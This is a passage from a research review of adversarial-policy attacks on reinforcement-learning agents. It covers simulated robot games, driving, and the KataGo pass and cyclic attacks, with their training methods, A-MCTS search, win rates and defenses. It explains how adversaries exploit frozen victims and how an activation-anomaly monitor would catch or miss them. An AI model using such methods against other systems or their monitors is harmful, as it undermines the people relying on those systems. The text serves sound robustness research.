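Gleave and colleagues also recorded 128 numbers from the hidden layers of each victim's network over 20,000 timesteps against each opponent. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to the activity against one normal opponent. They then used the model to calculate the probability of the activity that other opponents produced.

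Activity against the adversary was the least probable, and activity against the random opponent was only slightly more probable. Activity against other normal opponents was nearly as probable as fresh data from the first normal opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where it was as improbable as activity against the random opponent.

Unusual activity therefore can't fully explain the adversary's success. The random blocker pushed the runner's network almost as far from its normal range as the adversary did, yet the random blocker lost nearly every game. The adversary also leads the runner to take bad actions, which this analysis doesn't measure. A monitor that flagged improbable activity would probably catch the adversary, but it would also flag harmless flailing and some ordinary sumo wrestlers.

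### Stronger attacks on the same robots

A reward for winning tells the adversary little about where its victim is weak. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a second goal. From recorded games they trained one network to imitate the victim and another to predict what the victim would observe next. With these they could estimate how the victim would have responded if the adversary had moved differently. Besides winning, the adversary tries to maximise

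$$\lVert \hat a - a \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat o - o \rVert_1,$$

where $o$ and $a$ are the victim's actual next observation and action, and $\hat o$ and $\hat a$ are the predicted ones after the changed move. The double bars add up the absolute differences, so the best moves are those that barely change what the victim sees and greatly change what it does. The goal gets more weight at moments when the victim's action depends mainly on the adversary's body. In You Shall Not Pass this raised the average win rate from about 50% to 60%. With randomly generated weights it fell to about 40%. The method does require an attacker who knows the victim's observations as well as its actions.

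Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, dealt with a different problem. The training rewards in many games are not exactly zero-sum. In the video game StarCraft II, for example, a player may earn intermediate rewards for collecting resources, which take nothing away from the opponent. An adversary can then increase its reward without hurting its victim. Guo and colleagues instead maximised

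$$V_\alpha - V_\nu,$$

the adversary's expected reward minus the victim's. In a strictly zero-sum game $V_\nu = -V_\alpha$, so this is just twice the adversary's own reward and the method reduces to the original attack. In StarCraft II it won 98% of games, against 31% for the original attack. The match itself still had a winner and a loser, and only the rewards used in training departed from zero-sum.

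*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) keeps this objective and gives the adversary a prediction of the victim's next action as an extra input. The prediction comes from a network that learns to imitate the victim while the adversary trains. In one version, this network also learns to reduce the adversary's reward, so the adversary gets its predictions from a somewhat stronger copy of the victim. That version won 89% of games in Kick and Defend, compared with 80% for Guo and colleagues' method and 48% for the original attack.

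Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model, GPT-4o, to write the adversary's reward function. In each round, GPT-4o proposed four functions, the researchers briefly trained an adversary with each, and GPT-4o picked the best one to improve on; four rounds were enough. A second stage identifies the moments when a random action would harm the victim most, and gives the adversary extra reward for influencing the victim then. Finding these moments involves overriding the victim's actions, so in practice an attacker would need a private copy of the victim to experiment on.

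Each of these groups also reran the original attack. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversaries' win rates were:

| Work | Original attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 86% (best of five) | – |
| Wu and colleagues | about 50% | about 60% |
| Guo and colleagues | 52% | 74% |
| Bui and colleagues | 56% | 67% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 51% | 85% |

None of the reruns came near 86%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the choice of initial states. Much of the gap is probably due to their averaging eight runs, whereas the original figure is for the best of five adversaries. An attacker can discard failed adversaries, so the best of five is a fair measure of the danger, but it overstates what one training run is likely to produce.

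A win rate of 50 to 56% is only slightly higher than the normal blocker's 47%, so it would not establish on its own that anything unusual was happening. The masking test does establish this, and when Guo and colleagues repeated it, the runner's win rate rose from 48% to 97% against the original attack and from 26% to 98% against their own.

Guo and colleagues' result for StarCraft II is less clear. The masked victim avoided losing in 98% of games against the original attack but in only 24% against the new one. They read this as a sign of a stronger attack, but the new adversary may also have become a better StarCraft player, which would explain part of the difference. The same doubt applies to Jiang and colleagues' results, since their final reward for Sumo Humans includes points for standing upright and controlling the ring.

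Bui and colleagues tried the reverse experiment and hid the victim from the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker became useless, dropping from 38% to 1%. The original attack dropped only from 56% to 48%, and Guo and colleagues' version from 68% to 65%. These adversaries apparently win with something close to a fixed routine that doesn't require watching the runner at all. (In Kick and Defend, the figures before and after blinding are identical for all five opponents. That is a surprising coincidence for separate sets of 1,000 games, and probably not worth relying on.)

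### Sumo, draws and the number of dimensions

Lying on the ground doesn't help in Sumo, so Gleave and colleagues' humanoid adversary knelt in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less than the best normal opponents did.

Even these figures depend on a change to the rules. In the original game, a player who falls before the opponent has touched it gets a draw. Gleave and colleagues gave the win to whoever was left standing, so that an attack without contact could succeed. This was a sensible way to test whether posture alone can make a victim fall, but the results don't carry over directly to the original game. When Bui and colleagues ran the same attack with these draws allowed, it won 22% of games and drew another 39%. Their own adversary, which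 knelt on both knees and dodged, won 72 to 73%.

That sounds a lot like competent sumo, and Guo and colleagues' masking results suggest the same. With masking, a humanoid wrestler won or drew only 68% of games against the original attack, up from 65%, and 67% against Guo and colleagues' attack, up from 53%. Confusion seems to play a much smaller part here than in You Shall Not Pass, where it is obvious.

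The original attack did even worse in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because research on image classifiers suggests that networks with more inputs are easier to attack. A humanoid victim receives 24 numbers about its opponent's joints and an ant receives only 15, so an ant adversary has fewer to manipulate.

The hypothesis may well be true, but this comparison gives it little support because it doesn't isolate the number of dimensions. An ant has four legs and is presumably harder to topple, so it could receive misleading input and still stay upright. The two games also have different victims, with different network weights. The win rate depends heavily on the quality of the attack too, since Bui and colleagues more than tripled it in Sumo Humans without changing the number of dimensions. A cleaner test would use humanoids throughout, hide some of the opponent's joints,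 and train new adversaries for each setting.

Guo and colleagues' ant adversary avoided losing in about 88% of games by jumping to the ground before making contact, which the original rules count as a draw. Its training objective was the difference between its reward and the victim's. A draw gives both players the same reward, so the difference is zero, which is better than a loss. Under Gleave and colleagues' reward, a draw was as bad as a loss, so jumping gained nothing. Even a perfect wrestler cannot prevent an opponent from jumping off, so the fault lies in the rules. Accordingly, masking the victim made almost no difference, and its share of wins and draws went from 86% to 87%.

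### Retraining the victim

An obvious defense is to train the victim against the adversary that beats it. Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to handle a normal blocker. Wu and colleagues found the same problem with their retrained runner, which beat the adversary in more than 95% of games but a normal opponent in only 16.3% on average.

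Mixing in games against normal opponents during retraining largely preserves the runner's performance against them. In Gleave and colleagues' version, the normal blocker won 57% of games against the retrained runner, up from 48%. The decline was smaller in Guo and colleagues' version, where the runner's win rate against a normal opponent fell from 60% to 59%. Their retrained runner beat the adversary in 93% of games.

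As a harder test, Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against both of their retrained runners. These adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had, and they also beat the original runner. Unlike the first adversary, they won by lying in the runner's path and tripping it, which is much closer to what a blocker is supposed to do. The researchers interpret this as a sign that retraining had protected the runner against confusion, and they suggest going further by training against a large pool of opponents and continually adding new ones.

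A retrained agent's score against existing adversaries can be very misleading. In StarCraft II, Guo and colleagues retrained one agent against the original attack, and it then won or drew 87% of games against that attack but only 4% against their own stronger adversary. An agent retrained against the stronger adversary won or drew 99% of games against the weaker one. Training against a stronger adversary evidently works better, but even the second agent's score is weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

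### Driving, teams and physical robots

Jiang and colleagues also attacked driving agents by controlling other cars on a simulated highway. Their adversaries succeeded in 60% of attempts when the victim was merging, 55% when it was taking an exit, and 54% in a cut-in task, roughly twice the rates of the original attack. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the surrounding vehicles to make an existing driving agent fail, and reports that the agent's performance deteriorates. These attacks use ordinary driving actions, as the definition requires. But because driving isn't zero-sum, the success rates would be more informative if compared with the same adversaries' success rates against a very good driver.

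One existing attack on cooperative teams takes control of a single member and uses it to influence the others. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the team may fail simply because it has lost a member, and reports that having one member act at random was enough to raise the failure rate severely. Any attack of this kind therefore needs to do more damage than a randomly acting member, just as the prone blocker had to beat the flailing one.

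Much of the other recent work gives the attacker powers that an opponent lacks. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an attack that edits the numbers an agent receives as input, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that most changes the agent's action while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Its aim is close to Wu and colleagues' second goal, but their adversary could change the victim's input only by moving its own body. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains a driving agent alongside an adversary that also alters the agent's observations, and penalises the agent if its actions change much as a result.

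Research on physical robots has mostly used learned attackers as training aids. *Keep on Going* (2025) trained movement policies for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, with an attacker that finds vulnerable moments and disturbs the robot then, within a limit on the total disturbance. In a dance-imitation test, a policy trained without the attacker lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the policy trained with it tracked the dance more accurately. This training is useful for keeping a robot upright, but the result doesn't show how the robot would handle an opponent that can only move its own body.

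Humanoid boxing is the closest recent counterpart to the original games. *RoboStriker* (2026) trains boxers by a form of self-play and compares nine training methods. Its boxer won 68.5% of bouts against one trained by fictitious self-play, which draws opponents at random from past versions, and 76.2% against one that always trained against its own latest version. The results rank all nine methods with no cycles, but the runner in You Shall Not Pass might have looked just as dependable in a tournament without an adversary trained to exploit it.

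## How the Go adversaries were trained, and the passing attack

To attack KataGo, Wang and colleagues combined the frozen-victim method from the robot games with AlphaZero-style training. They modified a copy of KataGo's own code, mainly changing who plays the training games and how the search predicts the opponent's replies.

### Victim-play and the curriculum

In victim-play, the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and trains only on the positions where it was the adversary's turn to move, whereas self-play uses both sides' turns. If the adversary also trained on KataGo's turns, its policy head would learn to imitate KataGo rather than beat it.

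The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers with 96 channels each, while the main victim, a 2022 KataGo network that Wang and colleagues call Latest, has 40 blocks with 256 channels. One evaluation by the adversary's network takes about a 48th as much computation as one by Latest. The adversary's weights start out random, so at first it loses almost every game and can learn little about how to win from the results. KataGo's extra heads help because the network can learn to predict the final owner of each point from a loss as well as from a win.

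A curriculum makes the early games easier by starting the adversary against a weak victim and moving it to a stronger one when its win rate passes a threshold. Weak victims are easy to get because KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history. The first curriculum began with a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and went through four later ones before reaching Latest. None of these victims used search, and the win-rate threshold was 50%.

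Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary with a longer curriculum of 28 stages. Its first victim was a very early KataGo network, no bigger than the adversary's own. After the adversary reached Latest without search, the victim's network stayed the same, but its search increased over the later stages, up to 131,072 visits per move. From 2 visits onwards, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training Latest but less than 2% as many games, because each game takes more computation when the victim searches.

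### A search that predicts the victim

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's moves. This works well in self-play, where the opponent has the same network. But the adversary's network would predict KataGo's moves poorly, so Wang and colleagues developed a modified search called Adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS.

Each step of the search starts at the current position, where the adversary is to move. At a position $x$ of this kind, the search goes to the child $c$ with the highest score

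$$\bar V_A(c) + \alpha\, p(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S_A(x)-1}}{1+S_A(c)}.$$

This is almost the formula for ordinary search, but it counts positions differently. $p(c)$ is the probability that the adversary's own policy head gives the move, and $\alpha$ again sets how much the search explores. $S_A$ counts the positions in the tree at and below a point, except unfinished positions where the victim is to move. $\bar V_A$ averages the value estimates over the positions that $S_A$ counts. The unfinished positions are probably left out because the adversary's value head never trains on positions where the victim is to move, so its estimates there would be unreliable.

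When the walk reaches a position where the victim is to move, the search runs the victim's network on that position and draws a reply at random from its policy head:

$$c \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid x).$$

The walk alternates between these two rules until it reaches a new position. The rest works as in ordinary search, except that the final choice of move depends on $S_A$ instead of the ordinary count.

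The change matters most for traps. Suppose the adversary is considering a move with two possible replies. One refutes the move and leaves the adversary with a 5% chance of winning. The other is a blunder and leaves it with 95%. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent will look for the refutation, so the move's average falls towards 0.05 and the search abandons it. If KataGo's policy head gives the blunder a probability of 0.9, A-MCTS arrives at an average of about

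$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86.$$

The adversary will therefore set the trap over playing a solid move that would win 50% of the time. That choice would be terrible against a player who reliably found the refutation.

### How closely to model the victim

The version above, A-MCTS-S (for "sample"), predicts the victim's moves as if it played directly from its policy head, without search. These predictions are slightly inaccurate even for a victim that doesn't search, because KataGo normally averages its policy over several rotated and reflected copies of the board. A-MCTS-S++ does the same averaging, which takes up to eight times as much compute per prediction. In Wang and colleagues' tests of adversary search, it did no better than A-MCTS-S.

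Both versions tend to underestimate a victim that searches. The recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, corrects this by running a complete new search for the victim at every position in the tree where the victim is to move. With the victim's exact settings, this is a perfect model, although the victim may still play a different move because its search is partly random. These searches multiply the computation by the victim's search budget. An adversary with 600 visits facing a victim with 4,096 needs about 2.5 million victim visits for every move it makes.

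A partial simulation of the victim's search may be enough. Wang and colleagues examined 50 games in which the second adversary, using A-MCTS-S++, played KataGo with a million visits per move. The adversary lost nine, and in five of those it had held a winning position at some point. They replayed the last such position from each of the five with A-MCTS-R. Simulating 10 victim visits led to the right move in two positions, 100 visits in three, and 100,000 in all five. Simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits per move, which is small next to the victim's million. These five positions can't show how much the overall win rate would rise, because they were chosen from games where A-MCTS-S++ had failed, but a separate set of full games also showed an upward trend.

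They also propose a variant, A-MCTS-VM, that would train a copy of the victim's network to predict the victim's moves in games against the adversary. It would need about as little compute as A-MCTS-S, but copying the network requires access to the victim's weights.

### The first adversary

Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary with A-MCTS-S and the shorter curriculum. Training took about 92,000 games, compared with 57 million for Latest. It used 20.4 GPU-days on Nvidia V100s, or 0.13% of what they estimate Latest's training used. The adversary, searching with 600 visits per move, won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest, which played without search.

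The pass-adversary is named for the way it wins. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, describes a typical game. The adversary claims a small territory in one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and scatters weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and wins when the score is counted.

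The adversary plays ordinary Go very badly. *Human games*, another page on the site, lists two games in which Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat it by 314.5 and 253.5 points on a board with 361 intersections. The adversary is also specialised to one network. For much of its training it beat both Latest and the older network it had started against, but its win rate against the older one eventually fell to about 22%.

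### Why the pass loses

A small invented position shows what goes wrong. KataGo is White (O), the adversary is Black (X), komi is 6.5, and White is to move:

```
. . . O X . .
. X . O X . .
. . . O X . .
O O O O X X X
. . . O X . .
. X . O X . .
. . . O X . .
```

White controls the left side, and the two black stones there have no room to make eyes. Two human players would agree that these stones are dead and remove them, and White would win by 13.5 points. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the stones stay on the board. Each one sits in an area of eight empty points, which count for neither player because they touch both colours. Black's areas on the right contain no white stones, so they count in full.

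| What happens before both players pass | Black | White, with komi | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 16.5 | Black by 6.5 |
| White captures one of the two stones | 22 | 25.5 | White by 3.5 |
| White captures both stones | 21 | 34.5 | White by 13.5 |

White can capture either stone with four moves, so passing loses a game it could have won. KataGo's slightly milder version of the rules removes dead stones from pass-alive territory, but this doesn't help White. White's wall is not pass-alive, because Black could eventually capture it if White passed every turn. A single stone can also change the winner. If White put one useless stone into either of Black's areas and both players then passed, White would win by half a point.

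Wang and colleagues examined 250 games against Latest without search, and Latest passed and lost in 247 of them. After its final move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, Latest predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move from losing by 86.26. Near the end of these games, its predictions were typically wrong by about 223 points, while the adversary's were typically wrong by less than 2.

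Wang and colleagues suspect that these positions are too different from those in KataGo's self-play. The adversary's accuracy supports this, since even its much smaller network learned to judge such positions from games of this kind.

### Search and scripted opponents

A little search is enough to stop the attack. Using 200 visits per move, the pass-adversary won all 160 test games against Latest without search, but only 15.3% when Latest had 8 visits per move. Much of this drop came from the adversary predicting its victim's moves badly. With A-MCTS-R, which predicts them better, it won 87.8% against Latest at 8 visits. It won only 8% when Latest had 16 visits, and the attack failed at 32 or more. Giving the adversary more visits didn't help.

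Search protects KataGo from the passing attack because it uses the true result whenever it reaches a finished game. If the search tries a pass and then a pass in reply, it gets a loss, whatever the value head predicts. In the LessWrong forum discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, one commenter suggests that a very short search misses this loss because the network gives the opponent's pass too low a probability for the search to explore it.

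The first version of the paper reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo at a "near-superhuman" setting of 64 visits, according to the abstract quoted in a Reddit thread started by xutw21. According to a second-hand report in the LessWrong discussion, KataGo's creator, David Wu, could reproduce the attack on the policy head but found that even a tiny amount of search stopped the losing passes. He thought a bug in KataGo's code for matches against itself was a plausible explanation. Wang and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer to real match play and got the lower figures above. Those figures fit Wu's experience much better, but they don't establish what caused the earlier result.

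Passing can also cause trouble in KataGo's ordinary use. In some positions that the network badly misjudges, the search could take much longer to correct the error if it happened to try a pass followed by a pass in reply. The release notes for KataGo 1.12.4, *Various bugfixes for search and training*, describe a "crude hack" to reduce this problem.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the attack needed training at all. They wrote four simple opponents, each of which passes after KataGo does if that would win the game:

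- Edge plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as possible.
- Spiral also starts at the edge but follows a fixed counterclockwise order.
- Random plays any legal move.
- Mirror Go copies the opponent's last move, reflected across a diagonal.

Edge was the most successful script against Latest, winning 45% of games as White when Latest didn't search. The scripts usually won only because of White's komi, so they almost never won as Black. The pass-adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. None of the scripts worked well once Latest had at least 4 visits.

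The older network that began the curriculum was far more vulnerable. Although it had trained on millions of games of Go, without search it lost every game to Edge and to Random, which chooses its moves at random. Later self-play had evidently removed much of this weakness by the time of Latest, and the adversary learned to exploit what remained.

### The dispute over the rules

Many Go players thought KataGo had won these games. In xutw21's thread, a commenter who gave their rank as 6-dan called the research "completely worthless" and said nobody uses the ruleset. Others suggested that KataGo had played by human rules while the researchers scored it by different ones.

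KataGo's training counts against that second objection, because it covered many rulesets, with the current one as an input to the network. Wang and colleagues say that their version of Tromp-Taylor was the most common of these, although Wu estimates that it made up only a few percent of the data, or perhaps 10% or 20% if minor variations count. KataGo also has optional settings that make it pass earlier as a courtesy to human opponents. The researchers had switched these off, and most of their tests used a match program that doesn't support them.

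Kellin Pelrine, who later joined the project as its Go expert, raised a subtler objection in the thread. KataGo's training rules don't require a player to capture dead stones inside pass-alive territory, and he argued that the attack exploited this exemption. Adam Gleave, another of the paper's authors, replied that KataGo's territory in these games was not pass-alive, so the exemption didn't apply and KataGo would have lost under its training rules too. Pelrine accepted this and concluded that the attack was more than a trick with the rules.

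The best evidence is that with more search, under the same rules and with the same network, KataGo calculates that passing loses and plays on. If it were playing correctly under human rules, more search would give it no reason to stop passing. One critic in the LessWrong discussion withdrew his objection after others raised this point.

Tony Wang slightly overstated the case when he described the flaw as "a technicality that KataGo was trained to be aware of". Another commenter on LessWrong replied that the training could in principle have taught KataGo about it, but might hardly ever have produced such positions. A commenter in xutw21's thread suggested that this is because the losing side in self-play has no reason to pass, so it plays on until most of the dead stones are off the board. If that is right, KataGo learned the rules but rarely played a game in which this part of them decided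 the result.

People still disagreed about whether the flaw mattered. The same LessWrong commenter argued that KataGo's policy head only has to suggest moves for the search to check, and that training it to recognise such positions might make it weaker elsewhere. The commenter compared KataGo to a tired driver on a road strewn with lifelike models of children, with a few real children among them. The driver might well hit a real child, but that would be a poor reason to redesign driving lessons. Gleave conceded that the attack was "a little contrived" but thought the important question was why self-play hadn't found and fixed the weakness.

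Wu, posting in the thread as icosaplex, called the research good and interesting overall. He objected to describing KataGo with 64 visits as near-superhuman, because that is only true in the kinds of positions that self-play produces. He also gave an example unrelated to scoring, the "flying dagger", a notoriously complicated opening pattern in which several AlphaZero-style programs misjudged positions badly enough for a well-prepared human to exploit. KataGo avoids the problem only because its developers added human-selected variations to its training.

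The critics are right that this attack doesn't work against KataGo as people normally use it. It fails at 32 visits per move, and Wu says that competition games typically use millions. The attack still exploits KataGo's policy head, which on its own plays at roughly the level of a weak professional.

### Forbidding the pass

Wang and colleagues then blocked the attack with a rule hard-coded into KataGo. After each search, the rule sets the probability of passing to zero if the victim still has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. It also stops the victim from playing inside that territory, because a program that couldn't pass might otherwise fill in its own eyes and lose safe stones.

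With this "pass-alive defense", Latest won all 1,600 test games against the pass-adversary, which confirms that it lost the earlier games because it passed too early. The defense makes Latest slightly weaker. The defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the ordinary one without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. The defense also makes KataGo annoying to play against, because it keeps playing long after the game is decided.

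More seriously, the defense creates a new weakness. In a position called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and neither player can safely attack. Suppose two such groups share two empty points. If Black plays on one, White captures Black's group by playing on the other, its last liberty. The reverse happens if White goes first, so neither player should play there. Once the rest of the board is finished, both players should pass, but the defended KataGo usually can't.

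In one position that Wang and colleagues show, undefended KataGo, using 128 visits, passes and wins by 8.5 points. The defended version has to play into the seki, loses its stones there and loses the game by 25.5 points. They found this weakness when they trained an adversary that started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. The adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly, but it lost to undefended KataGo.

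According to *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's website, the researchers also used the defense to force the next adversary to learn something more interesting. They repeated the training from random weights against the defended KataGo, and the new adversary won by capturing large groups of stones.

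## The cyclic attack on KataGo and other Go programs

The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against the defended KataGo wins by capturing stones, so the dispute over scoring rules doesn't affect its victories. It gets KataGo to build a group that forms a closed ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it before KataGo defends. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. They learned of it only after training the adversary.

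### One game from opening to capture

A small invented position shows what the finished trap looks like. KataGo is Black (X), the adversary is White (O), and White's outer stones are safe:

```
. O O O O O O O .
O X X X X X X X O
O X . O O O . X O
O X O O . O O X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X X X X X X X O
. O O O O O O O .
```

Black's ring of 20 stones has two liberties, the empty points in its upper inside corners. If Black fills one, White plays on the other and captures the ring. If White fills one, Black can't attack the inner white group, because that group has an eye in the middle and Black would be filling the ring's last liberty. The ring is lost whoever moves first. If Black had captured the inner group in time, the 35 points on and inside the ring would have counted for Black. Now they will go to White, a swing of 70 points.

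In the game that Wang and colleagues annotate in most detail, KataGo played Black with the pass-alive defense and 1,600 visits per move. White's moves were poor from the start. Before move 10, KataGo's value head estimated Black's chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in Black's position would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20, White started a small square-shaped group in one quarter of the board. A player would normally judge this group dead. Elsewhere, White stayed mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and let Black take the center. Wang and colleagues suspect this helps the adversary later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

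At move 74, White began to use the dead-looking stones to set up an encirclement. Surrounding Black's stones in the top left took more than 100 moves, and by then those stones formed a ring. At move 189, Black could still have saved the ring and kept a huge lead with a simple defensive move, but KataGo played elsewhere, and after that Black could not save the stones. The game continued for another 109 moves, but Black never came close to recovering.

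Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move. Such a player would see enemy stones closing in on a big group without two eyes, and would probably defend the group.

KataGo's value head usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate then drops sharply, often only one move before the capture. In one randomly chosen game, the estimate fluctuated widely between moves 248 and 272 during a ko fight. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

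### Win rates and cost

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games:

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest, defended | 1 (no search) | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| Latest | 1 (no search) | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| Latest, defended | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Latest | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Latest | 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% |
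| Latest | 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The attack works at least as well without the pass-alive defense, so it doesn't depend on any odd behavior that the defense causes.

The last two rows are much less precise than the others because they rest on only 50 games each. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% and from about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% to 72% could easily be chance. The drop from 97.3% at 4,096 visits is too large to be chance. The researchers also had to split the ten-million-visit searches across 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in a reasonable time, which tends to make a program weaker for the same number of visits.

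Even so, a search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. That is 125 times the 80,000 visits ELF OpenGo used when it won all 20 of its games against professionals, and nearly 17,000 times the adversary's own budget. More search doesn't help the adversary. Against the defended victim at 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own and may have got slightly worse above that.

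Nobody has tested KataGo at these settings against top professionals, so Wang and colleagues estimate its strength indirectly. They start from ELF OpenGo's record against professionals and use games between programs to link its rating to KataGo's. By this estimate, KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 visits. At 512 visits it is more than 600 rating points above the top-ranked human, who should win only about 3% of games against it. The calculation assumes that strength is transitive, and the adversary is a clear exception. The estimate is probably still accurate enough for ordinary opponents.

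Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days on Nvidia V100s, about 109 times the computation used to train the pass-adversary and 14% of that used to train Latest. The estimate for Latest is a lower bound, so the true share may be smaller. At 4,096 visits, the adversary beat the defended victim in 64.6% of games after 750 GPU-days of training and in 94% after 1,206. The last thousand GPU-days added less than two percentage points at this setting, though they presumably helped more against deeper search, which the later stages of the curriculum trained the adversary to face.

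The adversary tends to win or lose by a large margin, because it gives up most of the board to build the trap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists sample games against KataGo at ten million visits. The adversary's winning margins ranged from 89.5 to 167.5 points, and it lost one game by 127.5 points and another by 282.5.

Wang and colleagues also studied ten games that the adversary lost to the defended victim at 1,600 visits. In each, the adversary had built a ring that was complete or one stone short. In four games, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and let the ring escape. Some of these mistakes occurred because its search modeled the victim as playing without search, so it predicted no defense and gave no priority to capturing immediately. In the other six games, KataGo broke through the encirclement or connected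 the ring to another group. These moves don't show that KataGo was responding to the threat, because they were also reasonable ways to finish a game it was winning easily.

### What search does

In a cyclic position, the value head usually becomes accurate only very close to the capture, so the search has to look that far ahead to correct the mistake. The number of possible lines grows quickly with depth. A search that tried five moves at every turn would have to follow 125 lines to see three moves ahead and about 390,000 to see eight. KataGo's search is far more selective, but it may take a very long time to find the capture if the policy head gives a low probability to one of the moves that complete the trap.

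The adversary's lower win rates against deeper search could have causes other than KataGo evaluating these positions more accurately. More search also makes the victim harder to predict and less like the opponents in the adversary's training. It might lead the victim to build fewer rings, which would protect it even if it evaluated them no better. Wang and colleagues found evidence that prediction matters when they tested an older version of the adversary. It won all its games using A-MCTS-R, which simulates the victim's search, but did worse with A-MCTS-S++, which does not.

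To test judgment directly, they took ten positions from games that the defended KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits to the same older adversary. Pelrine chose the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won, favoring positions where the right and wrong moves were clear. The researchers then gave KataGo more search:

| Visits | Positions where KataGo ranked a winning move first |
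|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

In one of the two positions that KataGo didn't solve with 500,000 visits, it preferred a move that only postponed the decision. In the other, it still chose a losing move. The test is good evidence that search improves KataGo's judgment, because the opponent plays no part in it.

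KataGo did much worse in a second test. The researchers took five positions from games in which the adversary had beaten KataGo at one million visits, again choosing KataGo's last chance to win. They gave KataGo one billion visits, about a hundred times as much search as programs use in typical computer tournaments, and it chose a losing move in all five positions.

The second test multiplied the search budget by 1,000, compared with about 310 for the first test's increase from 1,600 to 500,000 visits. But the positions in the second test were harder. The older adversary had never trained against more than 256 visits, so its training put little pressure on it to set traps that a deep search would miss. The second test also included only positions that a million visits had already failed to solve. Five such positions aren't enough to estimate how often a billion visits would fail in complete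 games, but they do support Wang and colleagues' view that more search alone is unlikely to remove the weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware.

To measure how deeply the adversary hid the capture, the researchers also counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the adversary could capture the ring. They did this for 25 wins by the older adversary and 25 by the final adversary against KataGo at ten million visits. The average was 6.4 moves for the older adversary and 8.4 for the final one, a difference that would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

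Six of the 25 earlier wins had a gap of only three moves, while none of the later ones had a gap below five. When the researchers gave KataGo more search in those six positions, it solved five with 500,000 visits. It still failed on the sixth with one million visits but solved it with 2.5 million. A three-move trap is therefore probably too shallow to beat a victim with ten million visits. Some of the difference in depth may again be due to selection, since shallow traps that fail never appear in a sample of wins. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small because the adversary wins most of its games even against a victim with ten million visits.

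### How the attack changed during training

Pelrine also followed how the attack developed during training. After about every tenth of the training run, he looked at five games against each of four defended victims: a very early KataGo network, a later one, Latest without search, and Latest with 4,096 visits. Every adversary win in these games came from a key capture that the victim had misjudged.

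At first the adversary followed no consistent plan. It soon beat the earliest network, usually with captures only a few moves deep, but progressed slowly against the others. These games suggest that KataGo's early networks have trouble counting liberties in many kinds of position when they play without search.

By about 220 million training steps, the adversary consistently beat the later network and Latest without search. It drew the victim into building a large group with few liberties, which was only sometimes a ring, and surrounded it with kos and single stones in atari. Often the victim then filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts connected. This left the whole group with one liberty, and the adversary captured it. A little search was enough to detect this threat, so the adversary still won almost no games against Latest at 4,096 visits.

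Around the same time, its win rate against the earliest network began to fall. Pelrine thinks this network was no better at recognizing the trap than the later ones, but made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, such as capturing stones in atari that it could have left alone. Some of these moves happened to save the big group. Human beginners often do the same thing because they can't tell when a defense is necessary. The final adversary also did much worse against this network than against Latest, even though Latest is the stronger player.

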